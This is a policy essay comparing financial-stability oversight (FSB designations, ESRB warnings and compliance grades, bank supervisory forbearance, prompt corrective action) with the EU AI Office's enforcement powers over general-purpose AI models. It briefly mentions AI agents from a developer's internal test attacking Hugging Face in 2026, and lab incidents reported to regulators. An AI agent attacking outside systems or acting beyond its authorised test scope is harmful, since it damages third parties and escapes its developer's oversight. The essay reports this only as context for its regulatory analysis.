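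Neither crisis supports the claim that losses stay with clients once a fund borrows or promises quick withdrawals. But they do support the industry's view that designating managers would have been the wrong remedy, since extra capital at the manager would not have put cash in the funds. The Bank of England chose a rule for the activity instead, and in March 2023 its Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in interest rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. Under that standard, a fund could hold 20-year bonds worth only about twice its clients' money.

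Rules for activities work only if authorities make them strict enough, and the 2017 recommendations did not prevent either crisis. In December 2022 the FSB reviewed those on withdrawals and proposed strengthening them.

### How insurers came off the list

The nine insurers that the FSB named in 2013 included AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial, the three that the US council also designated. The FSB continued to publish lists until 2016. In November 2017 it published no new list and left the old one in place. It later decided to suspend the naming of insurers from the beginning of 2020, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial Stability Board Welcomes Insurance Holistic Framework* reproduces that decision.

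The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) provided the replacement, its Holistic Framework. Each year, supervisors monitor both the whole sector and large individual insurers, and discuss together how to respond to the risks they find. Like the US council's activities-first approach, this can catch risks that many companies share.

In December 2022 the FSB (2022) ended its yearly naming of systemically important insurers for good. The IAIS (2022) explained that, after three years of use, the FSB considered the IAIS's Holistic Framework a "more effective basis" for assessing and reducing risk. PwC's *The FSB reaffirms its decision to use IAIS Holistic Framework assessments* reports that a later review reached the same result.

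Designation is hard to compare with the new framework because the FSB never tried designation in full. The extra capital it had planned for the designated insurers never took effect. The new framework has also not yet faced the failure of a very large insurer.

One kind of list remains. The FSB now publishes the names of insurers that must meet its standards for planning how to deal with their own failure, according to Insurance Biz's *IAIS welcomes release of the FSB's first list of insurers*. Authorities still have to name firms for this purpose because they cannot write such a plan for a whole sector.

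### Lobbying and the better argument

Medcraft's speech of November 2015 is the clearest evidence that lobbying mattered. He was speaking to fund managers at an Investment Company Institute meeting, where he thanked one of the institute's representatives for "tireless advocacy" and said he thought it had contributed to the recent change in the debate. He also said that IOSCO had pushed back against designation. IOSCO had its own interest in resisting, since designation would have given central banks and banking supervisors more influence over firms that securities regulators oversee. Medcraft was pleased that his colleagues had since gained a larger role in the FSB's work.

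However, officials had raised the winning argument before the industry did. The Office of Financial Research recommended in 2013 that analysts start from activities, and the FSB and IOSCO mentioned that approach in their first consultation. Officials had also made the points about agents, shock absorption and replaceable funds.

The quality of the argument for looking at activities is a weaker explanation for what happened after 2015. That argument gave no reason to shelve the method for finance companies, and the FSB never carried out its promised second look at individual firms. Fund companies had asked regulators to look at activities, but they then strongly objected to the draft recommendations on activities, according to the National Law Review's *Financial Stability Board Issues Final Recommendations Addressing Potential Risks* (2017). An industry can favour rules for activities and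 still dislike a particular draft, but that preference was much easier to hold while such rules were only an alternative to designation.

By the time the FSB suspended its list of systemically important insurers, all three US insurer designations had ended. Those three firms were a third of the original nine. The timing suggests that this also influenced the FSB, probably by weakening support for the list, whatever the merits of the new framework.

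### Entity, model or activity

AI regulators can have the same dispute over whether rules should apply to models, developers or uses. The AI Act's systemic-risk category covers models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's use, such as hiring.

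There is evidence for each level. DeepSeek-V3 matched models trained with far more compute, which is a reason to look at the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from a developer's own test, so the developer's internal controls mattered more than any released product. The harm from a slightly biased chatbot depends on how many people use the service.

A company facing designation can always argue that the risk arises at another level. The developer of an open-weight model can blame the businesses that deploy it, and those businesses can blame the model. Each may be partly right, so an authority that wants to avoid a fight has a respectable reason to commission a study first.

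The Commission is less likely to stall than the FSB was, because EU legislators have already decided to designate models and fixed the duties that follow. The FSB's members, from 24 countries and jurisdictions, had not agreed on what to designate among funds and managers or what duties would follow. But a delegated act specifying the criteria in Annex XIII could reopen the question of what to designate, and the Commission might hold back every designation until it was settled.

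Whether a duty applies to a company, a model or a service should depend on the remedy. Only a company can secure its servers and supervise its internal tests, so those duties belong with the developer. Testers evaluate a particular model, and only the operator of a service can count its users. All three kinds of duty can coexist, just as LDI funds now have borrowing rules while some insurers must plan for their own failure.

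If the Commission pauses to study the question, it could still designate models for which the decision does not depend on the answer, as the FSB could have done with finance companies. It should also set a date for ending the pause. In July 2015 the FSB set a target of spring 2016 for its recommendations on activities, but gave no date for returning to designation.

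## Warnings that must be answered: the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU set up in 2010, watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can't designate a bank or give anyone an order, but authorities that receive its recommendations must act on them or explain why they haven't. By contrast, when the Financial Stability Board shelved its plans for asset managers in 2015, nobody could make it explain why it never revisited them as promised.

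### Who sits on the board and how it votes

Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the ESRB. The governors of the 27 national central banks normally cast 27 of the 37 votes on its General Board. The other votes belong to the ECB's president and vice-president, the European Commission, the heads of the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities, and four leaders of the ESRB's advisory committees. National supervisors attend without a vote. No member may hold a post in the financial industry or a central government, or take instructions from anyone.

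The General Board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the members present, provided that two-thirds of the voting members attend. At the minimum attendance of 25 members, 13 votes are enough. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and so does a decision to publish a warning or a recommendation. If all 37 members vote, 25 votes are needed, so 13 central bank governors can block a recommendation or stop a warning from being published.

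If the AI Act's scientific panel followed the ESRB's rule for warnings, it could adopt a qualified alert with 21 votes when 40 members attended, instead of the 31 it always needs now.

The ESRB also has a stronger right to information than the panel. It normally receives data that don't identify individual firms. To see figures for a single firm, it must explain why the firm matters to the whole system and consult the EU agency for that sector. The agency can ask for better reasons, but once the ESRB supplies those, the authorities that hold the figures must share them. The AI Office can refuse even a well-justified request from the panel.

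### Two kinds of document

According to the ESRB, a warning draws attention to a danger and leaves the response to the recipients. A recommendation also sets out what the recipients should do and by when. Both go to public authorities, such as governments and supervisors, never to individual banks. The ESRB can also recommend changes in EU law to the Commission. It sends a copy of every warning and recommendation to the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments meet), the Commission and the three agencies.

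The duty to act or explain applies only to recommendations. The recipient must report its actions to the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and give reasons for any inaction. If the ESRB finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant agencies. If the recommendation is public, the Parliament may also invite the ESRB's chair to present this finding. The regulation contains no fine or other penalty.

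The General Board decides separately, case by case, whether to publish a warning. It must inform the Council early enough for governments to react, and then tell the recipients, who may publish their own views. Advance notice is fair to a government about to face public criticism, but it also gives that government time to argue for secrecy.

### The Dutch mortgage limit, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 the ESRB screened the housing markets of all 28 EU countries for dangers that could build up over about five years. It studied 11 countries in detail and warned Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It found no significant risk in Malta and expected existing policies and institutions to contain the risks in Estonia and Slovakia.

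The warnings went to government ministers because the remedies might include tax or housing policy, which central banks don't control. The General Board decided on 22 September to issue the warnings and make them public, and published them on 28 November. Governments prepared replies in the 67 days between, though they were not required to send them. HM Treasury's *ESRB warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2016), the British reply, pointed to the committee the government had set up in the Bank of England to deal with such risks.

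The Dutch problem was household debt. According to the ESRB (2019), households owed more than twice their yearly income, and about a third of mortgages exceeded the value of the home. *European regulator warns Dutch about vulnerable housing market* (DutchNews.nl, 2016) reported that the ESRB saw no sign of overheating in Dutch house prices.

In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Warning ESRB/2016/10* (2016), the government welcomed the analysis, but finance minister Dijsselbloem (2016) told parliament that the cabinet would take no additional measures, because earlier reforms already limited debt in a balanced way.

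One of those reforms was a legal limit on mortgages relative to the value of the home. The government had set it at 106% in 2012 and was lowering it by one percentage point a year, to reach 100% in 2018. Even at 100%, a household can borrow the full price of a €400,000 house. If prices then fall by 10%, it owes €40,000 more than the house is worth. Under a 90% limit, it would have borrowed at most €360,000 and could still repay the loan by selling.

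The Netherlands' own Financial Stability Committee had recommended a limit of 90% in 2015. The finance ministry didn't follow the advice, and no law required it to explain why.

On 27 June 2019 the ESRB replaced its warnings to six of the eight countries, all except Austria and the United Kingdom, with recommendations. It recommended that the Netherlands lower the mortgage limit, make banks hold more capital against mortgages, review the policies that encouraged people to borrow, and give its Financial Stability Committee a basis in law. The authorities saw these documents well before the public did. The Austrian Parliament's *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019) shows that the parliament received the recommendation for Luxembourg in July as a restricted Council document. The ESRB published the recommendations on 23 September, six days after the Dutch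 government wrote to welcome them.

The Netherlands now had to respond to the ESRB, which graded its response three times. Assessors based three-quarters of the grade on the content of the response and the rest on reporting and proportionality (whether the response matched the size of the risk).

The central bank complied fully on capital. A rule in force since January 2022 raised the average risk weight of the largest lenders' mortgages from about 8% to 13 or 14%. A bank that must fund a tenth of its risk-weighted assets with capital now needs about €4,000 for a €300,000 mortgage instead of €2,400. The government also raised some property taxes, cut tax relief for borrowers and promised more housing.

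The Dutch government did not lower the mortgage limit. The governing parties had ruled this out in their coalition agreement because a lower limit would make it harder for first-time buyers to get a home. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) found this explanation insufficient, since the government had never shown that the limit was low enough to contain the risk. Dutch officials told the assessors that they didn't dispute this conclusion from the point of view of financial stability.

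The overall Dutch grade was nevertheless "largely compliant", because the mortgage limit counted for only a third of the grade. Seven years after the warning, the limit was still 100%, the level the government had chosen in 2012.

### Grades for six countries

The ESRB published its first results in the ESRB's *Summary compliance report* (2021) and its second in the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2022):

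| Country | March 2021 | February 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Finland | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Fully compliant |
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
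| Sweden | Fully compliant | Largely compliant | Fully compliant |
| Recommended steps acted on | 7 of 17 | 14 of 19 | 13 of 18 |

In 2021 Denmark received the top grade after acting on only one of the four steps assessed. It had good reasons not to act on the other three, because stricter mortgage rules might have deepened the recession during the pandemic. Under "act or explain", a refusal counts as compliance if the reasons for it are convincing, so someone who sees only the grade would assume that Denmark had done what the ESRB recommended.

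By 2023 Denmark's reasons were much weaker. Households owed 241% of their yearly income in 2021, the highest ratio in Europe, but the government had not tightened lending limits or raised the minimum down payment. At first it sent no explanation on these points because it was a caretaker government after an election. It later listed measures from 2014 to 2018 and pointed out that house prices were falling. The assessors replied that the measures predated the recommendation and that prices had fallen only after the period under review. Denmark received a lower grade but no other penalty.

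Finland rose to the top grade partly because of how the ESRB scored it. In 2022 the ESRB had marked Finland down for failing to pass a law that would allow binding limits on debt payments relative to income. In 2023 it didn't grade the missing law, and it gave no weight to the binding limits because the authorities couldn't impose them without that law. Finland did introduce a non-binding limit, and this alone earned it a grade of full compliance.

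Luxembourg received the top grade all three times. Yet The Unassuming Economist (2022), a blog, reported that the ESRB's new assessment still found high risks in the housing markets of Luxembourg, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The grades measure how a government responded to the recommendation and don't show whether its housing market has become safer.

### Would countries have acted anyway?

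The final housing grades were mostly good, but compliance is weak evidence that the warnings influenced policy. All eight countries warned in 2016 had taken some measure by 2019, but several had planned theirs before the warning. The Dutch limit was following its 2012 timetable, and Austria's financial stability committee had already asked for new powers over mortgage lending. The ESRB's list of measures taken "since 2016" includes one that a committee in Luxembourg had recommended in July 2016, before the warnings.

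Housing markets can also cool without intervention. Real house price growth in Austria fell from 8.8% in mid-2016 to 0.1% in early 2017, even though the country had no binding powers over mortgages until December 2017. The ESRB warns countries when prices or debts look unusually high, so some improvement afterwards is likely even if nobody acts on the warning.

The pandemic also makes the later figures hard to interpret. The number of steps that governments acted on doubled between the first and second rounds of grading, perhaps because the ESRB had criticised them, but the economic reason for waiting had also weakened.

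The people who adopt the ESRB's advice often also carry it out. A central bank governor who votes for a recommendation may already have wanted the measure at home. The advice can help the governor persuade a reluctant finance minister, but a public document won't show whether it did. Some countries also lacked the legal power to follow a warning. The ESRB's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2016* (2017) drew lessons from that first round.

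The best evidence of the ESRB's influence is the timing of particular measures. Belgium redesigned its capital rule for mortgages after the 2016 warning, and the average risk weight rose from 10% to nearly 18%. Finland's supervisor announced its limit on debt payments after discussing a poor draft grade with the assessors. The ESRB adopted recommendations for Austria and Germany in December 2021 and published them in February 2022. Germany announced higher capital requirements for mortgages in January 2022, and Austria introduced binding lending limits that August. At least in Finland, the prospect of a bad grade probably brought the measure forward.

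A fair test would compare the countries the ESRB warned with similar countries it did not warn. The only candidates from the 2016 review are Estonia, Malta and Slovakia, which the ESRB did not warn because their risks were lower or better controlled.

### Dividends, a general warning and stablecoins

In May 2020 the ESRB recommended that authorities ask banks, insurers and some other financial firms not to pay dividends or buy back shares until at least January 2021, so that the firms would have more money to absorb losses. The ECB had made a similar request to banks in March, and in July it extended that request to match the ESRB's end date. Since the ECB's president also chairs the ESRB, it is hard to tell which body influenced the other. The recommendation added more for insurers, but it came too late for some, including Allianz, Germany's largest, which had paid its dividend earlier in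 May.

The ESRB published its first general warning, about the EU's financial system as a whole, on 29 September 2022. It urged companies and authorities to prepare for several severe shocks at once, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a surge in inflation. The Bank of England had started its emergency purchases of government bonds the day before. The warning specified no remedy and required no reply, so there were no responses to grade.

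An ESRB recommendation of September 2025 is closer to the AI Office's situation because it concerned the Commission's own reading of a law. It dealt with stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value. Some companies issue the same token inside and outside the EU, so in a panic holders everywhere might rush to redeem in Europe and exhaust the reserves there. The ESRB wanted the EU to stop allowing this arrangement, but the Commission had signalled that it was acceptable. The Commission therefore had to act on or answer advice it disagreed with, as the AI Office would under an act-or-explain duty.

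### Slow, and judged by colleagues

The ESRB took nearly three years to move from the housing warnings to recommendations. The first replies were due 16 months after that, and the final grades came in September 2023. Mortgage rates had risen sharply by then and prices were falling in several of the countries, so the ESRB was still grading measures meant to contain a boom that had ended. Housing debt builds up slowly enough that a late measure can be useful in the next boom, but an AI model may be obsolete long before a process this long ends.

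National authorities also assess each other. Three of the six assessors in 2023 worked for authorities in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, two of the countries under review. One of them had been the contact person on the follow-up form that the Dutch central bank submitted two years earlier (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2021). The ESRB assigned two assessors to each country and kept them from grading their own authorities. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors may still go easy on colleagues who will later assess the assessors' own countries. The results show no clear favouritism. The Dutch received a blunt verdict on the mortgage limit, and Finland and Sweden, which had nobody on the team, earned the same top grade as Luxembourg.

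It is harder to know how often members avoid criticising each other at all. The ESRB may keep warnings confidential, and its annual report has to include only those the General Board chooses to publish. The ESRB published no warnings about individual countries in its first five years. In 2016 it named eight countries and judged their measures insufficient, but issued warnings, which don't require an answer, rather than recommendations. It declined to judge the United Kingdom's measures, citing the uncertain effects of the vote to leave the EU.

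### Alerts compared with warnings and recommendations

| | ESRB warning | ESRB recommendation | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts it | General Board, mostly central bankers | General Board, mostly central bankers | 60 independent experts |
| Votes needed | Majority of those present | Two-thirds of votes cast | 31 of 60 |
| Who receives it | Governments and other authorities | Governments, other authorities, the Commission | AI Office |
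| Who else learns of it | Parliament, Council, Commission, three agencies | Parliament, Council, Commission, three agencies | AI Board, if the office plans a measure |
| What the recipient owes | Nothing | Action or reasons, by a deadline | A decision in two weeks, without reasons |
| Who judges the reply | Nobody, though the ESRB follows developments | ESRB | Nobody |
| Publication | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote | No rule |

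A qualified alert is more like an ESRB warning than an ESRB recommendation, because the panel doesn't have to propose a remedy. The panel's members have less to fear from naming names than the ESRB's do, since they don't regulate AI companies and won't face the same criticism themselves. But they know less about the firms they discuss than central bankers do about theirs, and they have no Parliament or Council to turn to if officials ignore them.

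### An act-or-explain duty for the AI Office

The Commission could require the AI Office to send its reasons to the panel and the AI Board on the day it closes an alert. It could add this duty to Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which governs the panel, without amending the AI Act, but representatives of the member states would have to approve the change. The AI Office would need no extra time, because it must already have reasons for its decision.

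The rule would have to define "act". Since the regulation doesn't list designation as a possible outcome of an alert, the definition should include it, along with opening an investigation and asking the provider to reduce the risk. Sending the provider one letter shouldn't be enough. The ESRB asked governments for several rounds of reports, and the office could likewise report after three months on what it had found and whether it intended to designate the model.

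The panel would then judge the reasons. The housing cases suggest how it might treat some likely ones:

| Reason for closing an alert | Closest housing case | Should the panel accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The office repeated the tests, and the model did much worse than the panel had thought | Sweden showed that most borrowers could cope with higher interest rates | Yes |
| The provider already follows the Code of Practice | Denmark listed measures older than the recommendation | Only if the office shows that they deal with the danger in the alert |
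| Designation would discourage European developers | The Netherlands wanted to help first-time buyers | No, because the danger remains |
| The office has too few staff | Denmark had a caretaker government | No, but the Parliament should know |

The panel could reach its verdict within two weeks, by a majority of the votes cast with at least 30 members taking part. If it had to find 31 votes again, the office could win because some members were busy. The office should have one chance to add to its reasons before the verdict, as governments had. The process would take about six weeks from the alert to the verdict, compared with 21 months from the housing recommendations to the first grades.

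Members who voted for an alert may be reluctant to accept that it was mistaken. The ESRB has the same bias when it judges replies to its own advice. The panel could reduce this bias by asking two members who did not draft the alert to write the assessment, and by publishing any dissent.

Publishing alerts about AI models needs more care than publishing the ESRB's housing warnings, which were about whole countries. An early announcement could damage a company that turned out to have done nothing wrong, or tell criminals which model to try. The office could publish a summary of the alert and its reply when it closed the case, or after six months at the latest, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The provider should have the right to publish its own account, as governments do when the ESRB criticises them.

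The duty to answer alerts would be most useful against quiet inaction. Officials who must put their reasons in writing, and expect experts to read them, will find it harder to close an alert because the developer is powerful. The duty would do less against open refusal. The Dutch government gave the same answer for years, accepted the bad grade and kept its limit. The AI Office has no voters or coalition agreement to cite, so it might find a public refusal more embarrassing. If it refused anyway, only a legal obligation to open a case could make it act.

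## When authorities have the power and do not use it

Few authorities refuse as openly as the Dutch government did over its mortgage limit. Most officials who hold back put the decision off. Economists have studied such forbearance mainly through failed banks, because after a failure they can examine what officials knew and when.

### Why waiting suits officials

A company that an authority wrongly designates knows about the decision and can sue, as MetLife did. People harmed by a missed designation may never learn that anyone could have prevented the harm, and they have no decision to contest. Officials therefore hear much more about wrongful designations than about missed ones.

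Waiting can still be the right choice. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous, and a two-month test would show for certain whether it is. A dangerous model does harm h for each month it stays outside the stricter category, and a wrongful designation does harm W. The expected harm is 0.6W if officials designate the model at once and 0.4 × 2h = 0.8h if they wait for the test. Waiting is better if h is less than 0.75W.

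Officials may calculate differently. If they bear all of W, through lawsuits and bad press, but only a tenth of h, they will prefer to wait unless h exceeds 7.5W. Waiting another two months with no test under way would add 0.8h of expected harm and produce no new information. Checking whether evidence is on its way is therefore a good way to tell preparation from forbearance.

Delay also costs less than action at first. In the early 1980s hundreds of American savings and loan associations became insolvent because they had lent at fixed rates for up to 30 years, and rising interest rates forced them to pay depositors more than they earned. Closing them in 1983 would have cost roughly $25 billion by later estimates, but the federal fund that insured their deposits had only about $6 billion. Regulators lowered the capital requirement from 5% to 3% and loosened the accounting rules, so many insolvent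 associations stayed open.

Edward Kane, an economist who called such firms "zombies", argued in *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989) that regulators' personal interests differed from those of taxpayers. Officials who hid the problem for a few years could leave with their reputations intact, while their successors would have to announce the losses.

An example shows why losses grow when an official waits to close an insolvent association. Suppose the association owes depositors $100 million but has only $95 million in assets, so closing it now would cost the insurer $5 million. The official lets it stay open, and its owners, who have nothing left to lose, invest in a project with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. If the project succeeds, the owners keep $5 million and the insurer pays nothing. If it fails, the insurer pays $20 million. Waiting has doubled the insurer's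 expected cost to $10 million, but half the time it will appear to have been the right decision.

The crisis eventually cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion, according to a 2000 estimate published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Forbearance doesn't explain the whole increase, because some associations that failed later were still sound in 1983, and property prices collapsed in several states. The regulators also couldn't have paid for the closures without money from Congress, an excuse that Kane's account can understate.

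Officials may also wait because acting would make their earlier supervision look bad. Boot and Thakor (1993), in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation*, modelled a supervisor whose ability the public doesn't know. Closing a bank suggests that the supervisor failed to keep it out of trouble, so a supervisor who cares about reputation closes banks later than would be best for society.

Suppose half of all supervisors are capable, and serious trouble develops at 10% of the banks they oversee, compared with 30% for weak supervisors. When a supervisor closes a bank, the public should lower its estimate of the chance that the supervisor is capable from 50% to 25%. If the supervisor keeps quiet and the bank recovers, the public never learns of the trouble. The incentive to keep quiet weakens if later investigators can establish when the supervisor first knew, because hiding a problem would then hurt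 the supervisor's reputation more than admitting it.

### Evidence from bank supervision

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, tested whether governments delay acting on failing banks for political reasons. They followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s, and about a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one.

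This is convincing evidence of delay because election dates usually have nothing to do with any particular bank's health. The result held after the researchers allowed for economic conditions, the banks' finances, early elections and loans from the International Monetary Fund. It is weaker evidence about independent supervisors in rich countries, because politicians often made the decisions in the study.

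*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that federal and state examiners in the United States give the same state-chartered banks. A rule requires the examiners to take turns inspecting each bank at fixed intervals. They use the same rating scale, and a bank can't choose who comes next, so differences between banks can't explain differences between the examiners' ratings.

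Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge. In states where the gap between federal and state examiners was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's emergency aid.

The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient toward banks that might later hire them. State examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions, and some states had fewer resources. Examiners can therefore be lenient without being corrupt. An examiner who wants to protect local jobs may give a bank another year, and the bank's later failure can do the town more harm than earlier action would have.

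Supervisors can also find a problem, record it and still fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but examiners did not prepare a formal finding on this until late 2022. They began drafting an enforcement agreement in summer 2022 but had not delivered it when the bank failed.

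Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become the Federal Reserve's head of supervision only in July 2022, so he was partly judging the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who disputed that part of the review. The count of warnings doesn't depend on either man's view, and it suggests that the number of letters a supervisor sends is a poor measure of enforcement.

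The European Central Bank (ECB) can require a bank with particular weaknesses to hold extra capital. *EU supervision of banks' credit risk* (European Court of Auditors, 2023) found that the ECB did not raise these capital add-ons in proportion to risk, and that for riskier banks it tended to pick figures near the bottom of the range its own method allowed. If extra capital doesn't repair bad controls, as a supervisor might argue, that is a reason to use a different power, but the report found that the ECB also did not escalate its measures enough where weak controls persisted.

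### Rules that force a supervisor to act

After the savings and loan crisis, the US Congress decided to take some decisions out of supervisors' hands. A law of 1991 created "prompt corrective action", under which a bank's capital ratios determine the minimum response. The levels have changed a little since, and these are the main ones today:

| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of total assets | What follows |
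|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must impose at least one stronger measure, such as a share sale, a merger or new managers |
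| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | – | The regulator must put the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents a better course |

The worst ratio decides the category. The regulator still has discretion in the middle rows, where it chooses the measure, and in the last row, where it can postpone closure if the FDIC agrees. It has to justify postponing closure in writing, so doing nothing is no longer the easiest option.

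*The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios after the reform without taking more risk to compensate. High profits in the mid-1990s also made it easier for banks to build capital.

The 2008 financial crisis was a much harder test of prompt corrective action. The GAO reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The losses were about as large, as a share of assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through it. The GAO recommended adding triggers that respond earlier than capital does.

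The 1991 law also requires an inspector general to examine each bank failure that costs the insurance fund more than a set amount and to explain how supervisors handled the bank. These reviews repeatedly found that examiners had noticed rapid growth and heavy lending to property developers years before the bank's capital fell. Capital falls only when a bank records its losses, after much of the damage is done.

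A bank with $1 billion in assets and $45 million in core capital has a ratio of 4.5%, which puts it in the second row of the table. If it admits $26 million of losses on its loans, its ratio falls to about 1.95%, and if its core capital is all tangible equity, the regulator must normally close it within 90 days. If it admits only $4 million and hopes the other borrowers recover, its ratio falls only to 4.1% and nothing happens. Examiners decide whether to accept the bank's optimism, so they can show forbearance when they value its loans instead of when they decide whether to close it. The finding that banks report worse loans to federal examiners suggests that this happens.

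Officials have even helped a bank stay above a trigger. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, count $18 million it received in May toward its capital at the end of March, which kept the bank in the top category. IndyMac failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The Treasury's inspector general exposed the arrangement afterwards.

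Silicon Valley Bank never reached a trigger, because the capital rules ignored the fall in value of the bonds it planned to hold until they matured. At the end of 2022 those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than the bank had recorded, and its parent company had about $16 billion of equity. The bank was still "well capitalized" until the week it failed. A rule can force action only on what it measures, but supporters can fairly reply that triggers were meant to set a minimum and never replaced the supervisors' other powers.

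### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Act contains no comparable trigger. It lets the Commission decide whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, and whether to use most of the enforcement powers that the AI Office gained on 2 August 2026.

The office had spent the previous year talking to providers informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The office would continue the talks and could use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The Act allows this order, since the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the office open a structured dialogue before it requests information.

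The talks had already had mixed results. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official who found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger ones hesitant to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires them to publish.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter that researchers and civil-society groups sent to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and to Henna Virkkunen shortly before the powers took effect. They urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

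The office sent its first formal requests within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date seems more likely, because he represents providers in dealings with the office and 29 August was a Saturday. That same week, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

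Virkkunen said the requests about security and testing went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate the models.

The other requests were about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said about 20 providers received them, whereas Mondaq reports more than 30 and says none of them had published a detailed summary or taken part in the informal talks. A missing summary is not always a breach, because providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

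According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq reports that a company that doesn't answer, or answers misleadingly, can still face the same maximum fine as for breaching the Act's other rules for general-purpose models.

The summer's incidents led the office to go a step further. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient before it sent its requests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The article also reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to depend on the companies' results.

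When the office sent the two companies a second set of questions in November, it was still analysing the answers to the first. Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are also possible. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as "investigating" the companies, but Virkkunen's remark suggests that no formal proceedings had begun. By early December there was no public sign of formal proceedings or a fine.

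Employees of AI companies can also report violations to the office confidentially, and businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A complaint can start an enforcement inquiry.

Staffing limits how fast the AI Office can act. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those 72 people amount to about two for each of the 30 to 40 or more requests sent in August, and they have other work. The Commission proposed 38 more enforcement posts. According to Soares, these depend on the 2027 budget, though WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, treats them as an expansion already under way.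 A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

### Preparation or forbearance?

There is a fairly strong case that this is ordinary preparation. The office could not compel anyone to answer until August, and the scientific panel had existed only since June. The office used its new powers 22 days after it got them, moving from voluntary documents to formal questions when the documents fell short. Evidence is still arriving, which can justify waiting. The office also has reason to be careful with its first decisions because a provider could challenge them, as MetLife challenged the US council, and companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing.

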